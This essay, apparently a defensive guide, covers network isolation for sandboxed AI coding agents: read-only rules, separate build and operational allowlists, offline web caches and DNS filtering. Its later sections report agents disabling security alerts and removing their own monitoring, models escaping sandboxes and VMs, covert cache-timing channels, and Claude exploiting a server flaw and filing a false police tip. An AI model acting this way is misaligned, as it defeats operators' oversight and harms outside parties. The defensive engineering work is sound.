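The rule for GET requests is based on the assumption that looking up a refund changes nothing, and several products offer presets based on the same assumption. OpenShell's read-only setting allows GET, HEAD (which retrieves a page's headers without its content), and OPTIONS (which checks what the server supports). *Codex CLI Network Proxy* describes a "limited" mode that allows the same three methods.

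The HTTP standards do not guarantee that GET and HEAD requests leave the server unchanged. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods* reproduces an early version of the HTTP/1.1 standard, which established the convention that these methods should only retrieve information. The same passage notes that nobody can guarantee a server will produce no side effects, and that some services treat them as a feature. Rose pointed out on the HTTP working group's mailing list that a later version defines a safe method by what the client requests and expects. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference for web developers, says the application on the server is responsible for following the convention, because the web server software cannot enforce it. A proxy in front of the sandbox has even less control over what the application does.

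TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* reports that OpenAI agents changed a public wiki in 2026 even though they were restricted to read requests, and that the company confirmed the incident on 5 September.

Read requests can also defeat the operator's purpose when the server works as intended. A ban on uploads would not have stopped the agents in the *Avalon-M1* audit that downloaded published fixes. Every read request also sends some information out, since the host's owner can record the path and any search terms in the address. An operator can reduce this by restricting those values. OpenShell's rules can require a parameter such as a version number to match a pattern, and if the parameter appears more than once, every value has to match.

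A read-only rule therefore works much better for a few known hosts than for the whole web. The payment company can read the provider's documentation and test whether looking up a refund has side effects. Nobody can check every site an agent might visit in this way, and a policy of "read anything, write nothing" depends on all of them following the convention.

### What request checks cost

Some software will not accept the added certificate, although OpenShell configures common tools such as Node.js, curl and Git to trust its certificate authority. Some services also require the client to identify itself with its own certificate, which the proxy cannot present unless it holds the client's private key. NVIDIA recommends exempting such connections from decryption. The proxy cannot apply request rules or add keys to exempt connections, so the operator must again trust the host as a whole.

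Decryption also makes the proxy a more valuable target than a single sandbox, because it can read source code, prompts and customer records and may hold the keys for many agents. Its logs need protection too. Telegram's bot API, one of the examples in NVIDIA's guide, puts the key in the path of each request, so a proxy that logs full URLs after adding the key would store it in plain text. An operator who cannot secure the proxy at least as well as the keys it holds may be better off with a domain filter and a narrowly limited test key inside the sandbox.

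The most persistent drawback is upkeep. A rule on `/refunds` stops working if the provider moves refunds to `/v2/refunds`, even though the host name stays the same. NVIDIA describes a cycle in which the operator reads the log of refused requests, works out whether the host, program, method or path caused the refusal, edits the policy and tries again. After deliberately replacing an approved program, the operator also has to restart the part of OpenShell that stores the program's fingerprint.

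Both OpenShell and the *Avalon-M1* proxy have an audit mode that records what the rules would block without blocking it, which lets operators correct a policy before it breaks anything. Audit mode is the default for request rules in OpenShell, so forbidden requests are logged but still go through until the operator switches to enforcement.

For the payment company, request rules are easiest to justify at `code.example` and `test.pay.example`, because these approved hosts accept both useful and harmful actions. A method rule would add little at `files.example`, which only serves downloads. A team with many kinds of task has much more to maintain, because the same host may need different rules for each kind. *Avalon-M1* covers 147 training environments, and its Go policies alone need the paths of each project and its forks. The *Avalon-M1* team switches to a stricter policy after setup, so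 the agent's rules don't have to allow everything the installation needed.

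## The case for separating build and operational environments

Installing software may take a few minutes and require connections to dozens of servers, whereas the agent's task can take hours and require very few. If both stages share one allowlist, it has to include every server that either stage needs, and the agent can reach all of them until the task ends. Engineers who favour separation would give each stage its own list.

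Presets show roughly how many hosts a build may need. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex has about 70 domains, including `google.com`, `azure.com` and `sourceforge.net`. An agent correcting a refund calculation doesn't need most of them, and it may not need any once the libraries are installed. The build, in turn, doesn't need access to the agent's model endpoint.

For the payment company, suppose the build takes 10 minutes and the repair takes four hours. With a single list, five hosts stay open for 250 minutes, or 1,250 host-minutes. If the build needs three hosts and the repair needs the other two, splitting the list cuts the total to 510 host-minutes. This is a rough measure, since one host that accepts uploads can be riskier than several that only serve files. The split also prevents risky combinations, because the payment key is absent while package installers run, and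 the agent can't reach the code host while it works with that key.

*Your Sandbox Shouldn't Keep Its Install-Time Network Access*, an article from the sandbox vendor Tensorlake, argues that a sandbox that needed `pypi.org` during setup should lose that access when code written by a model starts running. It proposes five successive stages called install, fetch, execute, deliver and sealed. Each stage has its own complete policy, and the operator replaces the whole policy at each boundary so that no permission carries over by accident.

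The audits in *Avalon-M1* suggest that it is risky to leave open the hosts a build uses, at least for tasks whose answers already exist online. In SWE-rebench V2, a set of programming tasks, sessions that fetched material from the network accounted for 11 of the 19 scores of 1.0.

### Builds without a network

Software engineers had reasons to cut builds off from the internet before coding agents existed. If a build downloads whatever version a server offers that day, nobody can be sure what went into the finished program. A hermetic build avoids this by fixing all the inputs in advance and running with no network access. In practice it usually works like this:

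1. A developer lists every dependency, including the dependencies of dependencies, in a lock file that gives an exact version and a cryptographic hash for each. Engineers call these pinned dependencies.

2. A download program fetches the listed files and calculates the hash of each one. If a hash differs from the recorded one, the build stops.

3. The build service turns off the network and builds the program from those files. A build script that tries to download anything else fails.

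A matching hash is strong evidence that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but it is not evidence that the file was safe at that point. Pinning a hostile package only guarantees that every build uses the same hostile package.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting the process that turns source code into finished software. SLSA's *Requirements*, an early draft, required hermetic builds at its highest level. These builds had to declare all their steps, sources and dependencies through "immutable references", which always point to the same file, and then run without network access.

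The stable SLSA specification omits hermetic builds, which were deferred from version 1.0 because, according to SLSA, the requirement might still have changed in ways that broke existing work. Hermetic builds also require substantial changes to the build platform and to each build, according to SLSA's *Producing artifacts*, from an edition that version 1.2 has replaced. SLSA's *Future directions* states that they may or may not return in a later level. SLSA is therefore useful for defining a build without a network, but it is weak evidence that such builds are normal practice.

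The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends separating and protecting each environment involved in software development (task PO.5.1). Its examples include dividing the network so that attackers cannot move between environments, limiting internet access to what is necessary, and regularly auditing each environment's access to the others. *E.3.2 Environmental separation*, part of the P-SSCRM framework for managing software supply chain risks, lists model training among the environments to separate. It also recommends that remote access to the build environment be rare, logged and approved by several people.

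This guidance does not fully fit agents. A coding agent installs, compiles and tests software as part of its task, so its sandbox is partly a development environment. The operator has to decide which of those activities belong in the build and which the agent must be able to repeat. A reasonable test is whether the activity needs anything new from outside the sandbox. Compiling and testing usually don't if the libraries are already installed.

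### Three strengths of separation

The simplest arrangement uses two network policies in one sandbox. Vercel lets customers change the policy while a sandbox is running, so they can install packages with open network access and remove that access before untrusted code starts. Tuttle recommends removing access to package registries at that point. In its guide to the coding agent OpenCode, Vercel tells customers to install the agent and then restrict outbound traffic to the model endpoints the agent needs.

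A program may open a connection during setup and keep it, so a policy change that affects only new connections would leave that one open. The *Avalon-M1* proxy closes every connection that began under the setup policy, including encrypted tunnels still waiting for a reply. It then checks each new request against the agent's policy. The command that changes the policy returns only when the new rules are in force, and the agent runs its first command after that. The rules are stored outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot edit them even though it has administrator rights inside.

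GitHub says its Copilot agent's firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover setup steps or MCP servers, the programs that supply an agent with extra tools. Setup steps therefore have the open network access they need, but a program that starts during setup and keeps running would remain outside the firewall while the agent works.

Even a clean switch leaves the files and background programs from setup in place. A stronger arrangement uses two sandboxes. The operator saves the build sandbox's file system as an image and starts a new sandbox from that image. Programs and connections from the build stop when the build sandbox shuts down, and the operator can scan the image before any agent uses it.

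The sandboxes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* start from images with separate layers for the operating system and programming tools, the task's dependencies, and its source code. Some tasks also need extra containers for services that the agent may use but should not modify. Beam's system attaches the images for these containers from the host machine as read-only volumes, so the sandbox can load them without network access or registry credentials.

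The strongest arrangement puts the two environments on separate networks, with different credentials and different administrators. An intruder who takes over a build server then has no login that works in the operational environment, and a single stolen administrator account cannot change the rules in both environments. Running two networks is probably excessive for a project with five hosts, but it makes more sense for a company that starts thousands of sandboxes from the same images, because one compromised build server could affect all of them.

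### How Codex cloud divides a task

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a "two-phase runtime model" for Codex cloud, the version of its coding agent that runs on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's guide to cloud environments, a task goes through these stages:

1. Codex creates a container and copies in the project at the branch or version the user selected.

2. It runs the setup script with internet access. For projects that use common package managers, Codex can install the dependencies automatically.

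3. It removes the secrets that the customer stored for setup and applies the internet setting for the agent, which is off by default.

4. The agent edits the code and runs checks.

5. The agent presents its answer with the changes it made, and the user can submit them to the project for review.

These defaults protect well against an agent that follows a planted instruction, because by then it has neither internet access nor the setup secrets. They protect less well against a hostile package. Package managers often run scripts included in packages, and during setup those scripts run while the secrets are present and the internet is open. OpenAI passes all traffic through a proxy to prevent abuse, but customers should still give setup only the credentials it needs, preferably with read-only rights.

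### Separate lists for separate roles

An operator can also divide access by each agent's job. Maiti defines a different allowlist for each role among the healthcare company's agents.

| Role | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Anthropic's model interface, GitHub, and the project tracker Linear |
| Operations | Anthropic's model interface, Slack and Telegram |
| Security audit | Anthropic's model interface, every machine in the fleet, and Google Cloud's metadata service |

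If all agents shared one allowlist, a research agent could post source code to Telegram, and an operations agent could contact every machine in the fleet. All of them could also query the metadata service, which can issue cloud credentials to the machine making the request.

None of these lists includes a package registry, so the operator has to install the agents' software beforehand or grant a temporary exception. Maiti acknowledges that exceptions are hard to manage when an agent needs a new destination during development. The company was still moving to the design that includes these lists, so they are better evidence of how to divide access than of how well the division works.

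More environments also give an operator more to keep consistent. Maiti found agents on different machines running versions 20.0.0 and 22.22.1 of Node.js, with different security controls. Building every agent's machine from one reviewed image would reduce both these differences and the need for registry access.

### Splitting the payment company's list

The payment company can divide its five hosts so that none appears on both lists.

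| Host | Build | Operation | What the agent has instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| `index.example` | Allowed | Blocked | A lock file with the chosen versions |
| `files.example` | Allowed | Blocked | Installed libraries |
| `code.example` | Allowed | Blocked | A copy of the project |
| `model.example` | Blocked | Allowed | Direct access |
| `test.pay.example` | Blocked | Allowed | Direct access |

The build sandbox fetches the project and its libraries, checks the hashes and produces an image. The company then starts the operational sandbox from that image and supplies the payment test key. The agent can call its model and run trial refunds, but it can no longer contact `code.example`, the riskiest host on the original list.

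The agent also can no longer submit its own repair. When it finishes, a small program outside the sandbox collects the changed files. An engineer reviews them, and the program then submits them with a token the agent never had. The operational sandbox therefore doesn't need detailed path rules for the code host.

Other losses are harder to replace. The agent cannot read a discussion of the fault on the code host, install a debugging tool, or fetch a change that a colleague made after the build. In this case the company suspects an outdated library, so the build should include a newer version for the agent to try, but somebody has to think of that before the task starts. If the company also removed the last two hosts, the agent would work entirely offline, which is a different proposal with its own drawbacks.

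### Requesting a missing dependency

Installing dependencies before an agent starts work can make it more reliable. GitHub's *Customizing the development environment for Copilot coding agent* notes that an agent can find and install them by trial and error, but that this can be slow and unreliable, and may fail completely for private packages.

Preparing the environment can fail too. In the forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, developers describe JavaScript projects they could not get working. One user explains that every dependency has to go into the setup script because the container has no internet connection afterwards. Another got the installation to work by skipping the scripts that packages run after installing, and called this "not ideal". The thread dates from around when OpenAI introduced configurable internet access, so it describes an early version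 of the product.

Some missing dependencies are easy to catch before the agent starts. For the agents it hosts, OpenAI suggests a setup command that checks for required software. If the command fails, the agent does not start, and the operator finds out immediately instead of halfway through a task.

If the agent discovers the problem later, it needs a way to report it. GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent* explains that Copilot adds a warning to its proposed change when the firewall blocks a request. The warning gives the address and the command that tried to reach it. An engineer can often identify the missing package from these details.

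Someone who isn't in a hurry to finish the task can decide what to allow. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an organisation's administrators can approve an internal package registry for all their projects and stop project administrators from adding their own entries.

Suppose the payment company's agent finds that the newer refund library needs a currency library that the image lacks. The company could handle the request as follows:

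1. The agent writes down the package name, the version and the reason, then continues with any work that doesn't depend on it.

2. An engineer checks who publishes the package and whether the refund library really requires it. A planted instruction could have prompted the request, so the agent's explanation is not enough.

3. The build environment downloads the package, adds its hash to the lock file and produces a new image.

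4. The company starts a new operational sandbox from that image and copies in the agent's changes.

This might take minutes if an engineer is available and a day if nobody is. The company can shorten the wait by approving common packages in advance. Reopening the network in the running sandbox would be faster, and Vercel supports it, but the agent's code would then run with the access the company reserved for the build.

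### What crosses the boundary

Harmful material can still enter through the build when the lists are separate. A malicious package's code may run only when the agent runs the tests, not during installation. In the payment company's operational sandbox, that code could read the source code and contact the model endpoint and the payment test system. With the shared list, it could also contact the code host. OpenAI warns that a dependency's README file can carry a prompt injection, so a package may affect the agent even if none of its code runs. Separation can limit the damage in both cases, but it does not replace checking packages.

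The operator can also limit what a package can do during the build by downloading its files without running any code from them, then turning off the network before installing it. *Avalon-M1* applies stricter rules to tasks that require a program written from scratch in Rust. Those builds run offline, accept only local packages or copies with known fingerprints, and ban packages whose code runs during compilation. The rules were meant to stop agents from submitting existing software as their own work, so they have no track record against malicious packages. Many ordinary Rust projects also rely on features that the rules ban.

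Images can contain files that nobody meant to include, and network rules don't catch these because they are already inside the sandbox. *Avalon-M1* describes two sets of training tasks whose setup had copied each project's full version history, including the published fix. In another set, 519 of 2,698 tasks still had the finished implementation on the project's main branch. The team now rebuilds each project's history to end at the task's starting point. It also found a server, supposedly written in Rust, that only started a Python program. A copy of Python had been left in the image, and the image build now fails if one remains, even under a different name.

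Credentials can pass from the build environment to the operational one in the same way. Codex removes its setup secrets, but the agent can still read ordinary environment variables and anything the setup script writes to `~/.bashrc`, where OpenAI suggests putting settings that need to last into the agent phase. The keys that Maiti's audit found were in a file of that name. OpenAI tells developers not to put keys in images, source code or logs, and a scan of the finished image can catch keys in recognisable formats. A safer approach is to issue a download key that expires when the build ends, so that any leftover copy no longer works.

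A shared cache can carry a problem from one person's task to another's. After setup, Codex caches the container's state for up to 12 hours, and on Business and Enterprise plans everyone with access to the environment shares that cache. Codex discards the cache if someone changes the setup script, maintenance script, environment variables or secrets. It doesn't do so when someone discovers that a package is hostile, so someone has to reset the cache by hand.

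SLSA requires that one build cannot insert false entries into a cache that another build uses, and that the result is identical whether or not the build uses the cache. An operator can get close to this standard by letting only the build service write to the cache and labelling each entry with a hash of everything that went into it.

Mirrors need similar protection. A mirror lets the build fetch packages from one internal server instead of several public ones, and gives the operator a single place to review them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a network policy that can send package requests to internal mirrors or selected snapshots. A snapshot from before a certain date excludes later hostile releases, as well as a published fix that the agent is supposed to work out for itself. However, Beam's agents can use these mirrors during a task, so the design replaces the public registry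 without fully separating the build and operational environments.

A package mirror that both environments can reach connects them, and it can itself be compromised, as one at OpenAI was. The payment company can let only the build environment contact its mirror. It should also keep the lock file where it cannot be changed from the mirror, so that an altered package fails the hash check.

The agent's edits can also affect the build environment. If the agent changes the lock file or a setup script and an engineer merges the change without reading it closely, the next build will act on it with wider network access than the agent has. Copilot's setup steps are stored in a file in the project's repository, so this can happen through an ordinary code change. The company should require separate approval for changes to files that control the build.

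### Evidence that separation works

Most of the argument for separation comes from reasoning about the design. A direct test would run agents on the same tasks under a shared list and under separate lists, then compare how much data left the sandbox, how many agents obtained a forbidden answer, and how many tasks they finished. The *Avalon-M1* audit of GitHub downloads provides half of this comparison, and repeating the audit on the same tasks after the policy switch would provide the other half.

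The repeat audit would have to check whether agents got answers from any source, including those outside GitHub. A drop in GitHub downloads could mean that agents had found another route, as they did after the team removed the fixes from the projects' version histories.

An operator can run smaller tests without waiting for a study. The payment company could install a harmless test package that tries to contact a server the company owns, both during installation and during the tests. It could then record which attempts succeed. It could also place a dummy key in the build and search for it in the operational sandbox. If its builds are reproducible, it could build the same image with and without the cache and compare the hashes.

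The company should also count requests for missing dependencies. An occasional request is normal, but if most tasks need a new image, the build is leaving out dependencies that the work requires. Engineers will then be tempted to open the registry to the running agent, which would again give it both build and operational access.

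## The case for no live internet access

Splitting the payment company's list still leaves the running agent with two live hosts, the model endpoint and the payment test system. Engineers who favour offline work would remove those too, because they think a capable enough agent may use any live connection to escape the sandbox. They argue that the operator should supply stored copies and simulations instead.

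OpenAI took this position for its own research on 23 October 2026. Business Standard quotes the company as saying that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". Frontier models are the most advanced ones a company is building. By then, OpenAI's models had escaped isolation twice, in the July attack on Hugging Face and through a DNS misconfiguration in September.

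### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI bases the rule on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Alignment research aims to make models act as their developers intend. According to OpenAI, a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training, so the company has less reason to rely on its good behaviour.

Training can also reinforce bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so a model that gets a high score by taking an answer from a website it was supposed to avoid becomes more likely to do so again. OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that graders penalise models for trying to exploit their test environments.

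Monitoring may detect an action too late to prevent harm, and an agent with enough access can weaken the monitoring. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports two cases from early October, both during internal programming work. One OpenAI agent turned off alerts to the security team, and another removed its own monitoring module. OpenAI concluded that both agents had interpreted ordinary programming instructions as permission.

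An operator can patch security flaws in its own sandbox but not in the websites an agent visits. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI considers live internet access useful for teaching models to browse, but thinks it also gives a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect outside systems.

That concern applies to approved hosts too. A review of each allowlist entry covers only the host's known features, but OpenAI's strongest models can find previously unknown flaws.

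### Which models, and for how long

The rule covers training and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, "most evaluation", but not customers' use of released models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during research, then more on alignment and system-level controls once a model is in use. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can give internally used models access to the wider internet, Slack and code repositories. A model trained without internet access may therefore have it later, when in use.

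OpenAI plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not describe them. One candidate is the "Control Room", which IT之家 says can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command. However, a person or an automated system must first notice the problem and give that command. If OpenAI published a threshold, such as a maximum time to detect an escape, outsiders could better judge whether a later decision to reconnect was justified.

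The payment company uses a released model, so OpenAI's point about unfinished alignment training applies less to it. But a malicious package or a planted instruction can cause harm at any stage of a model's training. Codex cloud's offline default already gives OpenAI's customers similar protection.

### Claude on live websites

Anthropic restricted live access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

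- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to avoid limits in a tool for fetching pages

Claude already had web access, so it didn't need to escape a sandbox to do any of this. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, in the server case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, then used a flaw on the university's server to finish its calculations. An allowlist that included the tool's domain would probably have allowed this too.

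In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police department says it received the tip on 18 July, and that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached its Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic discovered the submission ten weeks later, on 28 September, and the department called the delay unacceptable.

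The department published its own report, so Anthropic is not the only source for that case. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company withheld the names of most of the organisations, partly to protect their systems.

Press accounts differ on what Anthropic restricted. Infocom describes limits on Anthropic's newest models, while Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* describes a change to training. Search Engine Journal, which covers the report in more detail, says Anthropic extended an existing cutoff to all internal evaluations. The wider scope makes sense given the police tip, because a rule for only the most capable models would have missed Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models.

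The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. It also says its new detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case in testing. That test is useful, but it shows little about how the tools would handle behaviour Anthropic has not seen before.

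### Working from a stored copy

OpenAI's replacement for live access is an "offline world", which the company describes as "a vast set of indexed and cached web content", as quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. According to Punto Informatico, it includes an internal search index, copies of web pages and a message board where agents can work together. Engadget reports that agents still have browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments.

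In a typical offline cache, a search works like this:

1. Before the task starts, a collection program with internet access copies pages and builds an index of them. The agent has no control over this program.

2. The agent sends its search terms to the internal index, which returns a list of stored pages.

3. The agent opens one of them in its browser, and a server inside the boundary supplies the copy.

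4. If the agent asks for a page that the cache doesn't hold, the server returns an error.

The error in the last step is essential. Many ordinary caches fetch a missing page from the live site. A cache that did this for a sandboxed agent would send the agent's requests to the internet, along with any data the agent had put in the address.

Package installation can work the same way, using a dated snapshot instead of the live registry. Stored material also doesn't change between runs, so researchers can give two models the same task months apart.

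| Activity | Offline replacement | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Internal index | Anything published after the collection date |
| Reading a page | Stored copy | Content that the site generates for each visitor |
| Installing a package | Registry snapshot | New releases, including security fixes |
| Using an online service | Simulation | The real service's faults and recent changes |
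| Changing an account | Simulated account | Any effect on the real account |

For some tasks, the loss in the last row is an advantage. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. With no live connection, the same mistake would have produced an error message. A practice copy therefore protects much better if the operator also removes access to the original.

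The payment company could remove the last two hosts from its allowlist. It could move the agent program outside the sandbox, as in Claude Code, so that model calls no longer start inside the sandbox. It could also write a small simulation of the payment test system that accepts refunds and returns realistic replies.

The simulation would be only as accurate as the company's understanding of the provider. Suppose refunds are failing because the provider changed its interface last week, not because a library is outdated. The agent could write a repair that works for every simulated refund but fails on the real system. The company would still need to do a final test of the repair against `test.pay.example`. An engineer could do this outside the agent's sandbox after reviewing the code.

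### Red-teaming the boundary

A stored copy of the web gives an agent less reason to seek a live connection, but it does not block one. In September, a model got out of the offline environment OpenAI had built. The system around the copy has to block the connection, and *Managing frontier AI risk* describes that system as three layers: sandboxes, virtual machines, and network controls that cut the whole cluster of machines off from the internet.

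OpenAI red-teamed these layers by assigning teams of agents to find weaknesses and break out, under conditions that favoured the agents. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the agents ran on the company's most powerful models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, and used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A model in ordinary training has a different task and probably far less computing power to spend on escaping. The tests are therefore good evidence of which weaknesses exist, but they can't show how often a model would try to use them.

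After the July incident, OpenAI reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet, but it kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. According to Business Standard, the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI responded with software patches and tighter network restrictions, and reported the findings to the vendors.

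Services the agent doesn't need for its task, such as logging, are easy to overlook when drafting an allowlist. But a logging service accepts data from inside the sandbox and may send it outside, so the operator has to review it as carefully as it would a code host. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend red-teaming every service a model could access during training, including the internet cache.

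"No internet access" therefore means that OpenAI intends to keep its models off the internet, though the facility may still have outside connections. TechCentral.ie reported in October that some monitoring and testing processes still needed them. OpenAI's November statement that it cuts off the entire cluster may reflect later changes or refer only to the machines that run the models.

The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. According to Engadget, they changed the contents of a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data, and measured how long the data took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added monitoring for signs that models are trying to collaborate. The cache method does not provide internet access, but it could let one agent share an answer with another without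 a network connection.

According to OpenAI's summary of the exercise, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". There may still have been routes that were difficult to use or that triggered an alert. The finding also depends on monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI considers too weak to justify live access. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI claims its monitors currently catch every attempt to bypass security but warns that stronger models may find new weaknesses.

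These results come almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. The company supplied the attackers, ran the tests and judged how well its monitors performed, and the news coverage draws on its announcement. OpenAI contributed patches to open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the container isolation tool gVisor, so outsiders can check some of the repairs. They cannot check the finding about support services or the monitors' record in the same way. An outside team with similar access could repeat the tests and compare its successful attempts with the alerts they produced.

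OpenAI has made the tests a continuing requirement and reserved computing power for them. It uses the results in its safety cases, the structured arguments it relies on to decide whether training can proceed securely. Clubic reports that the company now requires a simulated attack before each frontier training run.

### The burden on researchers

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping data centres, which means physically separating them from the internet, would be very hard on researchers. According to Clubic, he said that research teams would practically have to live inside the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. Infocom reports that he also questioned whether the security benefits would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

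An anonymous OpenAI security engineer gave a related explanation on X in September. According to Infocom, training draws on many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. Someone has to keep the boundary intact through all those changes. The engineer still considered sandboxing tractable, though harder than the many people who told OpenAI to unplug its models seemed to think.

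OpenAI's design avoids much of the burden Adler describes because it disconnects only the models. Researchers stay online and, Clubic reports, still run experiments remotely. OpenAI also maintains that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet, so most of this work should be able to continue with a cache. Infocom considers it uncertain whether stored pages and simulations will work as well as open access. Researchers can measure how much task success an agent loses offline.

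The design still has drawbacks. In August, before announcing the offline rule, OpenAI wrote that stricter research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, it said its safety requirements slow the release of models. Both statements cover more than internet access, so neither shows the burden of the offline world alone.

Adler's objection is strongest against removing the remaining connections, which would bring a company much closer to the air gap that Adler considers impractical. Researchers need some way to start experiments, log in and collect results. But the red-teaming agents found weaknesses in the services that handled metrics, logging and authentication, so a company that keeps such connections has to test them again as its models improve.

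## Does an approved domain name fix where a connection goes?

The payment company keeps `test.pay.example` on its operational list to allow connections to one destination, the payment provider's test system. But a connection to that host involves five separate facts, and the network does not ensure that they match.

| Fact | Who supplies it | Who can read it outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Name looked up | The program in the sandbox | The resolver, and a filter on the route if the lookup is unencrypted |
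| Address contacted | The program, normally from the resolver's answer | Any filter on the route |
| TLS server name | The program | A filter that reads the opening message, unless the program encrypts the name |
| Certificate | The server | Under TLS 1.3, only a proxy that decrypts the traffic |
| HTTP host | The program | The server, or a proxy that decrypts the traffic |

Ordinary software uses the same name throughout a connection, so the TLS server name matches the host in the HTTP request. The standard that defines the TLS server name advises clients not to request a different host over HTTP, but a compromised program can ignore that advice and accept a certificate that doesn't match the server name.

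An allowlist is therefore only as reliable as the comparisons its filter makes. In June 2026, an engineer writing for Classmethod, a Japanese cloud company, pointed out that the Amazon Web Services (AWS) network firewall accepted the server name, HTTP host and address that the client supplied without checking them against each other.

### Filtering at the resolver

The operator can run a resolver that answers only for approved names. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* describes one such product, which checks queries leaving a customer's private network through AWS's resolver against lists of allowed or blocked names. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a sample design for coding agents in which the filter either logs queries for unlisted names (observation mode) or blocks them (enforcement mode).

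A resolver filter works for databases and file transfers as well as web traffic, because most connections start with a lookup. It needs no decryption and no changes to the programs in the sandbox.

However, the filter checks only the lookup. A program that already has an address can connect without a lookup, and a program that asks a different resolver avoids the filter. AWS acknowledges that queries sent directly to other resolvers bypass its DNS product, and says its network firewall can filter them. The operator therefore needs a rule that blocks every resolver except the approved one, and a second filter that allows connections only to addresses the approved resolver has supplied.

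In normal use, aliases cause the most trouble. A domain's owner can make one name an alias for another, often to put a site on a content delivery network, a group of servers that hosts many customers' sites. If `test.pay.example` is an alias for `edge.cdn.example`, a filter that lists only the first name may block the second, and the lookup fails. AWS's *Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall now supports Domain Redirection* (2024) explains that customers previously had to list every name in such a chain, but can now have a rule cover the whole chain.

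With that option, the operator trusts the owner of the first name to choose where the chain ends. This is usually reasonable, since the payment provider must be able to move its own service. But a provider may stop renting a host and forget to delete the alias, and someone else may then be able to claim that host. The approved name would then lead to a stranger's server, probably with a valid certificate. Comparing names and addresses would not detect this, because all five facts would agree.

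### Rules built from looked-up addresses

Traditional firewalls filter traffic by IP address and port. An operator who wants to use one with a list of domain names can schedule a program to look up each name and write the resulting addresses into the firewall's rules. In an example on the AWS security blog, a small program looks up `example.org` and stores its addresses in a variable that the firewall rules use.

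These rules check where the connection actually goes, so a program can't bypass them by stating a false server name. They can also cover any protocol.

Firewall rules that list IP addresses break when the addresses change. Each DNS answer includes a time to live, which is how many seconds a computer may reuse it, and large services often set this to a few minutes or less. Suppose the operator's program updates the rules every ten minutes, and the payment provider moves its test system one minute after an update. The sandbox soon gets the new address, but the firewall blocks it for up to nine minutes, until the next update. Meanwhile, the old address stays approved, even if the hosting company has given it to another customer. A large service may also give the firewall and the sandbox different addresses at the same moment.

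The AWS example handles only IPv4, the older and shorter form of internet address. An operator who copies it needs to add rules for IPv6 or turn IPv6 off in the sandbox.

Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, has the same difficulty because its standard network policies match addresses. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) argues that these policies are insufficient for agents because outside services change their addresses, and that operators need policies that accept domain names. The paper recommends Cilium, an open-source networking system for Kubernetes, and notes that Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services have equivalents.

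Cilium reads the DNS answers that containers receive and allows the addresses in them. This removes the delay of a scheduled lookup, because the firewall and the program use the same answer. Podala Narasimha's design first blocks all of an agent's traffic, then allows it to contact the cluster's resolver, a gateway that checks its tool calls, and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model endpoint. The paper reports no measurements of attacks, so its argument for domain-aware policies is based on how addresses behave.

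Shared hosting can make an address rule too broad even when the address is up to date. If the payment provider's test system shares an address with an unrelated website, a rule that allows that address allows both sites, whether a scheduled program or Cilium supplied it. The filter also has to read the TLS server name to tell the two sites apart.

### Filtering on the TLS server name

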